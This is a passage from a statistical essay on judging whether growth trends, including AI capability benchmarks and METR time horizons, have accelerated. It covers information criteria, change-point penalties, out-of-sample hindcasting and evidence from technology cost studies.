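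Lewis replies that the formula determines the size of the steps. If scores rose in a straight line with capability, the second of those improvements would be about 1.65 times as large as the first instead of twice as large, and Lewis notes that a clipped straight line fits the benchmark data about as well. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem because changing the formula would mostly affect small gaps between systems.

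The more serious worry is that the benchmarks have changed along with the systems. Designers choose questions that separate the current leaders, and many benchmarks introduced since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where newer systems are especially strong. Lewis finds that these benchmarks separate systems about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and suggests this could have produced some of the apparent speed-up in 2024. But Lewis calls the case "far from conclusive", because the formula may have correctly accounted for the sharper benchmarks.

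Time horizons are measured in minutes, but equal numbers of minutes are unlikely to be equal steps in capability. Lewis points out that if they were, the update from Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, to Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 719, would be a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. The logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the percentage of METR's tasks that a system completes, and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points. Lewis therefore suspects that the exponential trend partly reflects how quickly the time people need increases as tasks get harder.

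Lewis also thinks the 2024 bend in the horizons could come from the join between METR's very short tasks and its longer ones. METR found that leaving out the short tasks changes horizons by less than 10 percent, which makes this explanation less likely.

Even on a log scale, equal steps in the horizon may not be equally hard. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption. Using the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, it estimates how difficult each task was for AI and fits a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. The curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both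 are tenfold increases. The paper's models also predicted results for unseen groups of tasks better than METR's approach did, on all twelve measures.

The flat stretch may help explain the speed-up of 2024. Several systems of the GPT-4 generation had horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, so modest gains in ability could have carried their successors through the rest of the range quickly. This is an inference. Nguyen and Fithian do not mention the speed-up, did not use release dates in their fit, and say they are not challenging the exponential growth in METR's data.

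Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results counts against the inference. Once put on the same scale, METR's published horizons almost perfectly match the abilities they estimated, with an R² of 0.996 (where 1 is a perfect match). METR's straight-line assumption, applied to all the tasks at once, largely smooths over the flat stretch. The stretch therefore distorts the corrected horizons much more than the published ones, and is unlikely to explain a bend in METR's plot.

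Some conclusions hold under any relabelling of the scale. If one company's systems took two years to go from one score to another and a rival's took one year, the rival was faster over that range. A sharp corner in the series is also harder to remove by relabelling than a gentle curve, because the relabelling needs its own corner at exactly the same score. So if the data are precise enough to show a sudden change of pace, we can be more confident of the change's date than of its size. With noisy data, a smooth relabelling may remove the evidence for both.

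### Which measurements count

A graph of AI progress can include every system or only those that set a record on release. If it includes every system, the trend depends on what companies choose to publish. In July 2024 Meta released three versions of Llama 3.1 on the same day, with ECI scores of 115, 125 and 129. A year with many small, cheap models would pull the average down even if the best systems were improving quickly.

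Using only record-setters avoids this problem but favours lucky scores. If twenty equally able systems are tested instead of five, the highest score will be about 0.7 standard errors higher on average. For recent ECI scores, that is roughly one point, or about a month of progress at the latest rate. This bias is too small to explain a doubling of the pace, but it could matter over a few months.

How often companies release systems also affects apparent progress. Suppose capability improves by a steady 12 points a year. The best available score would be on average 6 points behind the underlying trend with yearly releases, but only half a point behind with monthly ones. Switching from yearly to monthly releases would therefore add 5.5 points of apparent progress.

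In one version of its analysis, Epoch AI fills the gaps between records by drawing a straight line from each record to the next and reading off a value for every day. Most of these values are not measurements. A hundred of them between two records will fit steady growth perfectly, so a test that treats them as independent will greatly overstate the strength of the evidence. Roodman avoided a population database with evenly spaced, filled-in values for a similar reason.

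More frequent real measurements can also distort the fit. Annual figures for world output include booms and slumps, and a year of high output followed by slow growth looks like evidence that growth falls as output rises. When Roodman used one figure per decade after 1950 instead of annual data, the median date at which modelled output becomes infinite moved from 2060 to 2041. Roodman's preferred date of 2047 comes from also leaving out everything before 10,000 BCE.

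A few points can matter just as much in the AI data. In an analysis of ECI data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found progress of 14 points a year among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 6 points a year among other models. It fitted these lines to 13 reasoning and 10 non-reasoning record-setters, out of roughly 200 releases. Half of the ten non-reasoning models came out after the first reasoning models and were never the best system overall. A line through the other five rises by only about 2.3 points a year, which makes the later speed-up look much larger. But if we also remove GPT-4, the earliest of the five, the slope rises to about 11.5 points a year, and most of the speed-up disappears. That slope is very unreliable, because the remaining four systems cover less than four months and have scores uncertain by several points.

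In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI repeated its comparison with four selections of data points: record-setters, the main numbered releases of three companies, the best score available each day, and the interpolated daily values. It reached the same broad conclusions each time. This agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because Epoch AI built both daily series from the record-setters.

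## Comparing fits with information criteria

After choosing a scale, a noise model and a set of data points, the analyst can compare how well the rival curves fit. An information criterion combines a curve's likelihood with a penalty for each parameter, because extra parameters give the curve more freedom to fit noise. The lowest score is the best.

### AIC and BIC

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike introduced the best-known criterion in 1973. The Akaike information criterion is

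AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

where L is the highest likelihood the curve can reach and k is the number of parameters. If the errors are independent and normal with a constant spread, −2 ln L equals n ln(RSS/n) plus a constant that is the same for every curve. Here n is the number of data points and RSS is the residual sum of squares. The spread of the errors counts as a parameter too, so k is one higher than the counts given earlier for each family of curves.

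AIC estimates how well the fitted curve would predict a second record produced by the same process at the same dates. The likelihood on the first record overstates this. Fitting one ordinary parameter raises the log-likelihood by about 0.5 on average above what the true value would give, because the estimate adapts to the noise. On a second record, with different noise, the same estimate gives a log-likelihood about 0.5 lower on average than the true value would. The total gap is therefore about 1 per parameter, which becomes a penalty of 2 because AIC is calculated from −2 times the log-likelihood.

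The target makes sense even if every candidate curve is wrong. Grønneberg, Hermansen and Hjort (2014), in *Estimation, Inference and Model Selection for Jump Regression Models*, describe it as the Kullback-Leibler distance from the true process to the fitted model, which measures how much worse the model predicts than the true process would. A wrong curve still has "least false" parameter values, which bring it closest to the true process.

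AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter is too small when there are few data points for each parameter. The corrected version, AICc, adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1). With 20 points, this is 2.7 for a curve with four parameters and 6.5 for one with six.

The Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, has a different aim. It is

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

and it approximates −2 times the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the record, averaged over the model's possible parameter values. A flexible model does poorly on this average if most of its parameter values fit badly, even if the best ones fit very well.

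With eight or more data points, BIC penalises each parameter more heavily than AIC does, and the gap widens as the record grows. Suppose the true curve is a straight line and an analyst considers adding one useless ordinary parameter. The larger model will have the lower AIC about 16 percent of the time, however long the record. It will have the lower BIC about 8 percent of the time with 20 points and less than 1 percent with 1,000. The heavier penalty also makes BIC more likely to miss a real but small bend.

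Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same measurements on the same scale. To compare a fit to logarithms with a fit to raw values, the analyst must first add twice the sum of the logged measurements to the score of the log fit.

### An example with twenty points

Suppose a growth record has 20 points, and an analyst fits three curves to its logarithms: a straight line (constant growth), a quadratic (steadily rising growth) and two separate lines with a jump between them. The six parameters of the last fit are two levels, two slopes, the date of the break and the spread of the errors.

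| Curve | RSS | k | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.00 | 3 | −53.9 | −52.4 | −50.9 |
| Quadratic | 0.50 | 4 | −65.8 | −63.1 | −61.8 |
| Two lines with a jump | 0.40 | 6 | −66.2 | −59.8 | −60.3 |

For the quadratic, for example, 20 × ln(0.50/20) is −73.8, and adding 2 × 4 gives an AIC of −65.8.

The straight line scores at least 7 points worse than both other models on every criterion, so the growth rate probably changed. The other two models score much closer together. The break model's smaller residuals lower its score by 20 × ln(0.50/0.40), or about 4.5 points, relative to the quadratic, but its two extra parameters add 4 points under AIC and 6 under BIC. The break model is therefore better by 0.5 on AIC, while the quadratic is better by 1.5 on BIC and 3.3 on AICc.

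An analyst who reported only one criterion could announce either a break (using the AIC) or a smooth acceleration (using the BIC) from the same 20 numbers.

### Why the date of a jump is not an ordinary parameter

All the scores in the table apply the same penalty for the break date as for one more slope. But the analyst finds the date by trying every possible one and keeping the best. If each line needs at least three points, there are 15 places to put the break, and so 15 chances to find one that fits the noise by chance.

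The theory behind AIC and BIC assumes that the likelihood varies smoothly around its peak. The date of a jump violates this assumption because the likelihood changes in steps as the date moves. It stays constant while the date moves between two measurements, then changes abruptly when the date passes a measurement and moves it from one line to the other. Siegmund points out in *Model Selection in Change-Point Like Problems via a Modified Bayes Information Criterion* that the usual derivation of BIC does not apply for this reason.

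As measurements over a fixed period become more frequent, the error in a break's estimated date shrinks faster than the error in a slope or a level. For records made up of flat segments with jumps between them, Grønneberg and colleagues find that taking four times as many measurements halves the typical error in a segment's level but cuts the typical error in a jump's date to a quarter. The right penalty for estimating the date depends on how much searching over possible dates improves the fit by matching noise, not on how easily the date can be estimated.

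Ninomiya (2014) calculated this gain in *Change-point model selection via AIC*. As a candidate date moves away from the true one, in either direction, the log-likelihood follows a random walk that drifts downward. The search picks the date where the walk is highest. For a modest jump, the log-likelihood there is on average 1.5 higher than at the true date. On a second record, the log-likelihood at the chosen date is on average 1.5 lower than at the true one. These two differences add up to 3, compared with 1 for an ordinary parameter, so AIC's penalty for the date should be 6 instead of 2.

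In the example, this raises the break model's AIC from −66.2 to −62.2. The quadratic now wins by 3.5.

If a jump is very large compared with the noise, the search almost always finds the right date and chance adds little to the fit, so a penalty of 6 is too large. Ninomiya accepts this because the criterion will select a large break even with a penalty that large. The exact penalty matters when the break is small enough to be in doubt.

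Ninomiya also tested both penalties on simulated series with no change, using AIC to choose between constant variance and one change in variance. With a penalty of 2, AIC selected a change in 49 percent of series with 50 points and 69 percent of series with 400. With a penalty of 6, the figures were 9 and 16 percent.

The low penalty did little to help find small real changes either. When the standard deviation rose from 0.9 to 1.1 halfway through a 50-point series, AIC chose a change 60 percent of the time with the low penalty, hardly more often than when there was no change. With the higher penalty, the rate was only 16 percent. Fifty points contain too little information to detect so small a change reliably, even with a lower penalty.

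### How much should BIC charge?

There is less agreement about BIC. Yao (1988), in *Estimating the number of change-points via Schwarz' criterion*, counted each break date as one parameter and proved that, given enough observations, BIC finds the right number of shifts in the mean of independent normal data. Ninomiya calls this a "naive" BIC because it treats the break date as a regular parameter.

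Yao's theorem does not settle how many parameters the break date should count as. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2024), in *Change-Point Detection and Data Segmentation Chapter*, show that the same proof works for any larger penalty that grows more slowly than the number of data points, so it also covers counting the date as three parameters. The theorem also assumes that each break stays at the same fraction of the way through the record as the record grows. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz note that this is unrealistic for a typical time series, where new data arrive only at the end.

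In 2007, Zhang and Siegmund derived a modified BIC for shifts in the mean from the Bayesian average that BIC approximates. Its penalty is ln n for each new level plus 2 ln n for each break date, minus an amount that depends on how the breaks divide the record.

A rough calculation shows why estimating a break date can add a larger penalty than estimating a level. Suppose all 15 dates in the example are equally plausible beforehand, but only one fits well. Averaging over the dates then divides the model's probability by 15, which adds 2 ln 15, or 5.4 points, to its score. An ordinary parameter adds only 3.0. If five neighbouring dates fit equally well, averaging divides the probability by only 3, and the date adds 2.2 points. The penalty for the date is therefore largest when the data single out one date, though such a break usually also improves the fit a lot.

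Hall, Osborn and Sakkas, in *Inference on structural breaks using information criteria*, instead apply Ninomiya's weight of three to BIC, and find that it performs well in simulations of ordinary regressions. *Structural Break Inference using Information Criteria in Models Estimated by Two Stage* (2013), by the same authors, extends the method to regressions in which an explanatory variable is correlated with the errors. In its simulations, AIC with each break date counted as one parameter usually selected three or more breaks in series that had none, when up to five were allowed, which is a strong reason not to use it.

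The table gives the result of each rule in the 20-point example.

| Criterion | Charge for the date | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| AIC, date as one parameter | 2.0 | break, by 0.5 |
| AIC, date as three parameters | 6.0 | quadratic, by 3.5 |
| BIC, date as one parameter | 3.0 | quadratic, by 1.5 |
| Modified BIC, break halfway through | 4.6 | quadratic, by 3.1 |
| BIC, date as three parameters | 9.0 | quadratic, by 7.5 |

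The modified BIC is only a rough guide here because its formula is for flat segments, not sloping lines. Even so, the break model scores best only under the criterion that performed worst in simulations.

As with a structural-break test, a good score for a break model does not prove that a jump occurred, however large the penalty for extra parameters. Grønneberg and colleagues distinguish counting real jumps from approximating a smooth curve with a series of flat pieces. If growth accelerates smoothly, more data will justify more breaks, since each one brings the approximation a little closer. If the number of breaks keeps rising as the measurements become denser, this suggests that the true curve is smooth.

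### A kink costs less than a jump

Many claims that growth has sped up are about a kink rather than a jump. Moving the date of a kink slightly changes the curve only slightly, so the likelihood is smooth enough that AIC's usual penalty of 2 per parameter should apply to the date, provided that there really is a kink. A kink also needs one parameter fewer than a jump. The total AIC penalty is 10 for a curve with a kink and 16 for two lines with a jump.

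This difference could change the conclusion in the example. The best kink can't fit better than the best pair of separate lines, so its RSS is at least 0.40. Suppose it is 0.45. The kink's AIC is then −65.9, nearly the same as the quadratic's −65.8 and well below the jump's corrected −62.2. The quadratic's BIC is only 0.9 lower than the kink's.

The corrected penalty for a jump is therefore some reason to doubt that the level jumped, but it may be no reason to doubt that the growth rate changed suddenly. An analyst who compares a quadratic only with two separate lines can easily mistake evidence against a jump for evidence of gradual acceleration.

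Using the wrong penalty for the kink can cause the opposite mistake. If the analyst applied Ninomiya's penalty of 6 to it, the kinked model's AIC would rise to −61.9 and the quadratic would appear clearly better.

### Tests for models that are not nested

The usual likelihood-ratio test checks whether a larger model improves on a smaller one by more than chance would explain. It requires nested models, and the quadratic and break models are not nested. AIC and BIC can still rank them, but do not show how much of the difference in their scores could be due to chance.

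Vuong's test, published in 1989, estimates this from the individual data points. For each point, the analyst subtracts one model's log-likelihood from the other's. If the models are equally far from the truth, these differences should average about zero. The test statistic is

z = (sum of the differences)/(s√n)

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. In the example, the sum is half of 4.5, or about 2.2 in favour of the break. If s is 0.5, the standard error is also about 2.2, so z is 1.0 and the break's better fit could easily be chance. Subtracting half of AIC's extra charge of 4 leaves a lead of only 0.2, even with the date counted once.

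The test assumes that the points are independent and that the likelihood is smooth, so the date of a jump is a problem here too. It also assumes that the two models' best approximations to the truth make different predictions. If growth was constant, the best quadratic and the best break model are the same straight line. The fitted models then differ only because of noise, and z no longer has the distribution the test relies on. The analyst should therefore rule out constant growth first.

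A simulated likelihood ratio avoids most of these assumptions. The analyst simulates thousands of records from the fitted quadratic, adding noise like that in the data. The analyst then fits both models to each record, searching for the break date again each time, and calculates how much better the break model fits. If the break model beats the quadratic by 4.5 points or more in a large share of these records, its advantage in the real data is no evidence against the quadratic. The analyst then repeats the procedure with records simulated from the fitted break model.

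The simulation needs no separate penalty for choosing the break date, because the search can fit noise in the simulated records just as easily as in the real one. However, the simulated noise must be realistic. If real disturbances last for years and simulated ones vanish at once, the break model will improve the fit too little in the simulations, and the real break will look stronger than it is. The two halves of the exercise can also reject both models, which would suggest that neither curve is right, or reject neither, which would mean that the record cannot distinguish them.

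A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one model divided by its probability under the other. Each probability is averaged over the model's parameter values, weighted by the prior, which is how plausible each value was before anyone looked at the data. BIC gives a quick approximation, in which a difference of 1.5 points corresponds to a Bayes factor of e^(1.5/2), or about 2 to 1. If the analyst instead averages over the 15 dates, and only one fits well, the factor is about 7 to 1 in favour of the quadratic. If five dates fit equally well, it is only about 1.4 to 1.

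The priors affect the result directly. Suppose only a narrow range of jump sizes fits the data, and one analyst's prior covers twice as wide a range as another's. The first analyst's prior puts about half as much weight on the sizes that fit, so the evidence for the break is about half as strong. More data does not remove this factor of two, but may make it unimportant. A careful analyst reports the result under several priors, especially if no theory predicts how large the jump should be.

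A leave-one-out score measures predictive accuracy directly. The analyst removes one point, fits the curve to the rest, calculates the log-probability of the removed value, and does the same for every other point. The score is the sum of these log-probabilities, and higher is better. For ordinary models with independent errors and many data points, the score usually ranks curves much as AIC does.

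In leave-one-out cross-validation, the break model does worst relative to the quadratic at the points next to the break. Suppose each of the two lines is fitted to ten points, and a point beside the break lies 0.20 from its line. When the analyst removes that point and refits the line, the gap grows to 0.31. If the point also lay 0.20 from the quadratic, removing it would widen that gap only to about 0.23, because the quadratic is also fitted to the points on the other side of the break. The estimated break date may also change, so the analyst must search for it again after each removal.

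In a growth series, nearly every left-out point has neighbours on both sides, so a leave-one-out score mostly tests how well a curve fills gaps. But the dispute between a break and a steady acceleration is about what comes after the last point. Positive autocorrelation makes the gaps even easier to fill, because the neighbours share part of the left-out point's error.

### How large a difference deserves attention

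Analysts commonly treat a difference of less than 2 points as negligible and one of more than 10 as strong evidence. A difference of Δ corresponds to a relative support of e^(Δ/2) to 1. The break's original AIC lead of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1.3 to 1, while the quadratic's corrected lead of 3.5 gives 5.9 to 1. The quadratic's lead of 11.9 over the straight line gives nearly 400 to 1.

These ratios can look more certain than they are, because another record from the same process would give a different score. With the spread assumed for Vuong's test, the standard error of the difference in AIC between the quadratic and the break is about 4.5 points. The quadratic's lead of 3.5 points is less than one standard error, so it is a reason to lean towards the quadratic but not to discard the break.

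Autocorrelated residuals make the differences too large, because the formulas treat every point as independent. As an extreme example, suppose each of the 20 points is entered five times, giving 100 measurements. The copies add no information, but the break's advantage in fit grows from 4.5 points to 22. AIC then favours the break over the quadratic by 14 points, even with the date counted as three parameters. Epoch AI's interpolated daily values have a similar effect.

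Ordinary autocorrelation has the same effect to a lesser degree. If half of each year's error carries over into the next, 20 yearly measurements contain roughly as much information about a slowly changing trend as 7 independent ones. In the example, the quadratic would then improve on the straight line's fit by about 5 points instead of 14. After the penalty for the extra parameter, the seemingly overwhelming evidence that the growth rate changed would become fairly weak.

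Hall and colleagues tested how often autocorrelated errors produce false breaks by simulating series of 120 observations with no break, in which half of each error carried over to the next observation. BIC produced false breaks in more than 40 percent of the series when the break date counted as one parameter. Counting the date as three parameters reduced this to below 7 percent, but real breaks were then often missed when there were two and the second reversed the first.

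A larger penalty is therefore only a partial remedy. Including the autocorrelation in the noise model and estimating it together with each curve is better. Estimating it from the residuals of a straight line would exaggerate it if the series is accelerating, because the line would leave long runs of residuals with the same sign even if the measurement errors were independent. In a short record, constant growth with lasting shocks and accelerating growth with brief shocks may fit about equally well.

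## Testing the curves on data they have not seen

AIC estimates how well a fitted curve would predict a second record over the same dates, but a forecast concerns later dates. To test a curve's forecasts, an analyst can hide the end of the record, fit the curve to the rest and compare its predictions with the hidden data. This is out-of-sample validation, which researchers often call hindcasting when they repeat it from many past dates.

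### The expanding window

The simplest version has one cut-off. *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995), for example, compared 17 curves on 25 series of telephone use from 15 countries, holding back the last 10 or 11 years of each. The result then depends heavily on what happened in those particular years. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, describes a fuller version that moves the cut-off through the record:

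1. Choose a first cut-off that leaves enough points to fit the most complicated curve.
2. Fit every candidate, including any search for a break date, to the points up to the cut-off and to nothing later.
3. Forecast the later points, at horizons chosen in advance.
4. Score each forecast by the logarithm of forecast over outcome.
5. Move the cut-off forward by one point and repeat until no later points remain. Then average the squared errors, separately for each horizon.

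Raw errors would favour curves that run low, and the log scale prevents this. Hyperbolas need an extra rule on either scale. A hyperbola fitted to an early stretch may reach infinity before the target date, and one such forecast makes the average error infinite. The rule is to use the median error, which stays finite as long as fewer than half of the forecasts fail this way.

### Why randomly hidden points flatter flexible curves

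Ordinary cross-validation holds out points chosen at random from the whole record. Like the leave-one-out score, it mostly tests how well a curve fills gaps in the data. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) lists this among the common objections to using cross-validation on time series.

Estimating a hidden year from its neighbours is easier than forecasting. Suppose a lasting shock hits the series every year. An analyst who hides one year and guesses that its logarithm lies halfway between those of the years on either side will typically be off by 0.7 times the size of a yearly shock. A forecaster who knows the true growth rate will typically be off by 1.0 times that size one year ahead and 3.2 times ten years ahead. So a curve that bends to pass near every visible point can score very well on hidden points, even though its bends contain no information about the future.

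*Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) compared how closely different validation methods estimate a model's true forecasting error. Ordinary cross-validation ranked best on 31 stationary series, whose average and spread stay roughly constant. It was among the worst on 31 non-stationary series, a category that includes any series that keeps growing. Methods that test only on later data did best on those.

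*lassopack* (2019), a guide to statistical software, notes that random hold-outs are still valid for models that predict each value only from earlier values, provided that the errors are uncorrelated. Growth curves fitted to dates rarely meet that condition.

### How far ahead to forecast

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derive how forecast errors grow when shocks last. If an analyst estimates the growth rate from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years, the expected squared error in the logarithm is

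K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the size of a typical yearly shock. The τ comes from future shocks, which no curve could predict, and τ²/m comes from error in the estimated growth rate. With m = 5, future shocks account for 83 percent of the squared error one year ahead but only 20 percent twenty years ahead.

Extending a curve of the wrong shape adds another error, which also grows with the horizon. Suppose growth follows the accelerating curve from the first section, and an analyst knows today's growth rate exactly but assumes it will stay constant. The forecast falls short by a quarter of a doubling after 8 years, one doubling after 16 and four doublings after 32. This error is small one step ahead, so chance mostly decides which curve forecasts better, and a straight line can win even if growth is accelerating.

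Longer horizons separate the curves better but leave fewer tests. With m = 5, a 20-year record yields 105 forecasts if the analyst uses every cut-off and every horizon. Only five of them look ten years ahead, and all five cover years 10 to 16, so a single boom in year 13 would distort them all. An analyst who chooses the horizon after seeing the scores can often choose which curve wins. Epoch AI set the main horizon for its AI measures in advance, at six months.

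Because the windows overlap, the usual formulas for statistical significance exaggerate the evidence. Farmer and Lafond therefore simulate many copies of their dataset from the model under test, with the same lengths and volatilities, and run the whole hindcasting procedure on each copy. If the real errors lie well outside the range of the simulated ones, that is evidence against the model. An analyst comparing two curves can do the same with each curve in turn, as with the simulated likelihood ratio.

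### How a break model can lose when there was a break

A fitted break model cannot predict its break in advance, because it forecasts a straight line on the log plot until the growth rate changes. Its score therefore depends mainly on how soon its forecasts adjust after the change.

This example assumes that the break curve from the first section is the true curve and that measurements have no error. The quantity doubles every 8 years until year 16 and every 4 years after that, with a measurement every 4 years until year 32. The table gives the errors, in doublings, of four models forecasting 8 years ahead. A minus sign means the forecast was too low.

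| Cut-off | Target | Straight line | Kink, date searched for | Kink, date set to year 16 afterwards | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 12 | Year 20 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Year 16 | Year 24 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Year 20 | Year 28 | −1.10 | −1.10 | 0 | −0.32 |
| Year 24 | Year 32 | −1.07 | 0 | 0 | +0.18 |
| Root mean square | | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The analyst who searches for the date accepts a kink only after two measurements have followed it. This caution is reasonable because, in year 20, the record fits a kink in year 16 with a new doubling time of 4 years as well as it fits one in year 18 with a doubling time of 2.7 years. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) similarly argues that, in economic data, the date of a recent break may be fairly easy to find while its size remains hard to estimate.

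The quadratic has a lower error than the break model, 0.59 to 0.78, even though growth did break. It bends upward as soon as the year-20 measurement comes in high, while the break model responds later. If growth continued at the new rate, the quadratic would overshoot the next three measurements by 0.48, 0.64 and 0.73 doublings. The break model would make no further errors, but its overall error would fall below the quadratic's only when the year-44 measurement arrived.

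If an analyst who has seen the whole record sets the break at year 16, the break model's error is 0.56, lower than the quadratic's. The entire improvement comes from the forecast made in year 20, when nobody could have known the break date. Setting the new doubling time as well would reduce every error to zero, even for forecasts made before the break, but that would be an ordinary fit to known data. Epoch AI's separate trends for reasoning and other models did best on three of its four measures, but they raise the same concern because Epoch AI chose the split after reasoning models had appeared.

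A smooth curve can also forecast well because of a measurement error. Suppose the year-16 measurement was accidentally 10 percent too high. The error would add upward curvature to the quadratic and raise its forecast for year 24 by 33 percent. The forecast would then miss by 0.59 doublings instead of 1.00, and the quadratic would seem to have predicted a speed-up that had not yet begun. Had the measurement been 10 percent too low, the forecast would have dropped by 27 percent. A single early success for an accelerating curve is therefore weak evidence.

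The signs of the errors over time are more informative than the average score. After a real break, a break model should forecast too low for a while and then improve, while an accelerating curve goes on to overshoot. If growth is accelerating instead, the break model should keep forecasting too low at successive cut-offs, even if the analyst keeps updating its latest growth rate. The analyst needs several cut-offs well after the supposed break to see this pattern.

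### Forgetting old data

An analyst can also adapt to a change without modelling it, by fitting a plain trend to recent data only. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example with 500 observations whose average changes after the 250th. An estimate from all 500 falls halfway between the old and new averages, while an estimate from the last 250 uses only data from after the change. Similarly, if growth rises from 3 to 5 percent halfway through a record, the average over the whole period is 4 percent.

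If a short window forecasts better than the full sample, the old data had become misleading, but this doesn't show whether the cause was a sudden break or smooth drift. In the simulations of *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026), a well-chosen window reduced the typical forecast error by at least 28 percent relative to the full sample, both when the parameters broke suddenly and when they drifted smoothly.

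*High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* reports that the ideal weights on past data fade roughly exponentially with age when changes are small and frequent. When there is one large break, the weights are constant within each regime and lower before the break. With a short growth record, the two weightings are likely to give similar forecasts, so comparing their scores would seldom show which kind of change occurred.

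### What the technology studies found

Technology offers many long series for this test. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) studied six measures of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which went back to the nineteenth century. The study kept only record-setting performances and allowed for correlated errors. Constant exponential growth did not fit any of the six measures, and doubling times got shorter in all of them.

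They then compared a hyperbola, a double exponential and two exponentials joined at a kink. The kinked curve had a lower BIC than the hyperbola on five of the six measures, and the hyperbola beat the double exponential on four, but the differences were too small to rank the curves. The evidence against constant growth is stronger. Both the kinked curve and the hyperbola fitted significantly better than a plain exponential. The kinked curve's result is overstated because the likelihood-ratio test allowed for two extra parameters but not for the search for the kink's date. The hyperbola's result doesn't have this problem because fitting it involves no such search.

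These curves were all fitted to known data, and the team said such fits are an unreliable guide to prediction. It expected the kinked curve to forecast poorly, because a model that allows one change of trend gives no reason to rule out another, but it did not test this.

Two years later, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran a hindcasting study on the costs of 62 technologies, with records spanning 10 to 39 years. They compared six formulas, including Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. For every possible cut-off date, they fitted each formula to the earlier data and measured the logarithmic error of its forecasts of the later data. They dropped one formula because it forecast poorly, which left 37,745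 errors to analyse.

Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. By the study's error model, a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. The ranking depended on the horizon. A formula using only annual production did worst at short horizons, while one combining annual and cumulative production did worst at long ones, probably because of its extra parameter. The dropped formula, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted the known data well but made large, erratic errors on later data.

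The study is strong evidence that extra flexibility can ruin a forecast. It provides much less evidence about breaks and acceleration, because none of its six formulas had a break or a growth rate that rises with time alone. Its records were also short. Nagy and colleagues cited the longer information-technology series as a sign that Moore's law may hold only over short spans.

Wright's law suggests one way to predict a break. If production of solar panels suddenly began to grow faster, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in their cost, while Moore's law would predict no change in the trend. A model that ties cost to another variable can therefore predict a change of pace, if someone can forecast that variable.

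### Later tests

Farmer and Lafond repeated the exercise on 53 technologies, treating shocks as lasting. Each forecast needed only six years of data, so they could make 8,212 forecasts. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as their formula predicts, once they allowed shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated.

They also varied the length of the window. If breaks were frequent and large, short windows should have produced smaller errors than long ones. Instead, the errors fell as the window grew from 4 yearly changes to 16, roughly as expected if each technology had a constant average rate of improvement. Some of the series contain clear breaks, but these were not large or common enough to make the trends useless. There was also no sign of general acceleration, and at long horizons progress was slightly slower than forecast. However, the study left out 13 technologies whose improvement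 over the full record was not statistically significant, and a forecaster at an early cut-off could not have known which ones to exclude.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested Wright's law again on data for 51 products and technologies, and again found it and Moore's law almost equally accurate. The two laws coincide when cumulative production grows exponentially, as it usually did. The Wright's law forecasts also used the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) expects the two laws to diverge once the deployment of wind and solar power slows, and treats the choice between them as unresolved.

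Some later work disagrees with the 2011 study about whether exponential trends last. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites a large body of work supporting constant long-run rates, and treats S-shaped stretches as short-term features of noisy exponentials. The disagreement may be partly due to the length of the records, since a slow rise in the growth rate is hard to see in twenty years of data.

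Sood, James and colleagues (2012) compare sudden and smooth change more directly in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*. In their "Step And Wait" model, performance stays flat, jumps, and stays flat again. Unlike a single fitted break, the model also forecasts the size and timing of future jumps, using the history of the technology and of others like it. The team held out the last five years of data for 25 technologies, and the model predicted those years better than exponential and S-shaped curves did, although the team also built versions of those curves that could learn from other technologies.

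This result favours jumps in level over changes in the growth rate. The data record the best product on the market, so they stay flat between improvements. Over a long period, jumps of similar proportional size at similar intervals produce exponential growth. The study therefore supports modelling the steps when forecasting a few years ahead, but gives little reason to expect a lasting change in the growth rate.

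S-curves have had a mixed record. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, tested them on the spread of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Forecasts from their preferred S-curve, which is asymmetric, were typically within a factor of two of the actual value, even when the technology had reached only 5 percent of its eventual level and the forecast was for decades ahead. But every technology in the sample had already levelled off, and someone forecasting a young technology does not know whether or when it will do so.

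Standard fits also tend to put an S-curve's ceiling too low. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, found that this bias can persist even after 30 percent of the curve is visible. When growth exceeds an early S-curve forecast, the forecast may only have set the ceiling too low, so its failure is not by itself evidence for exponential or faster growth.

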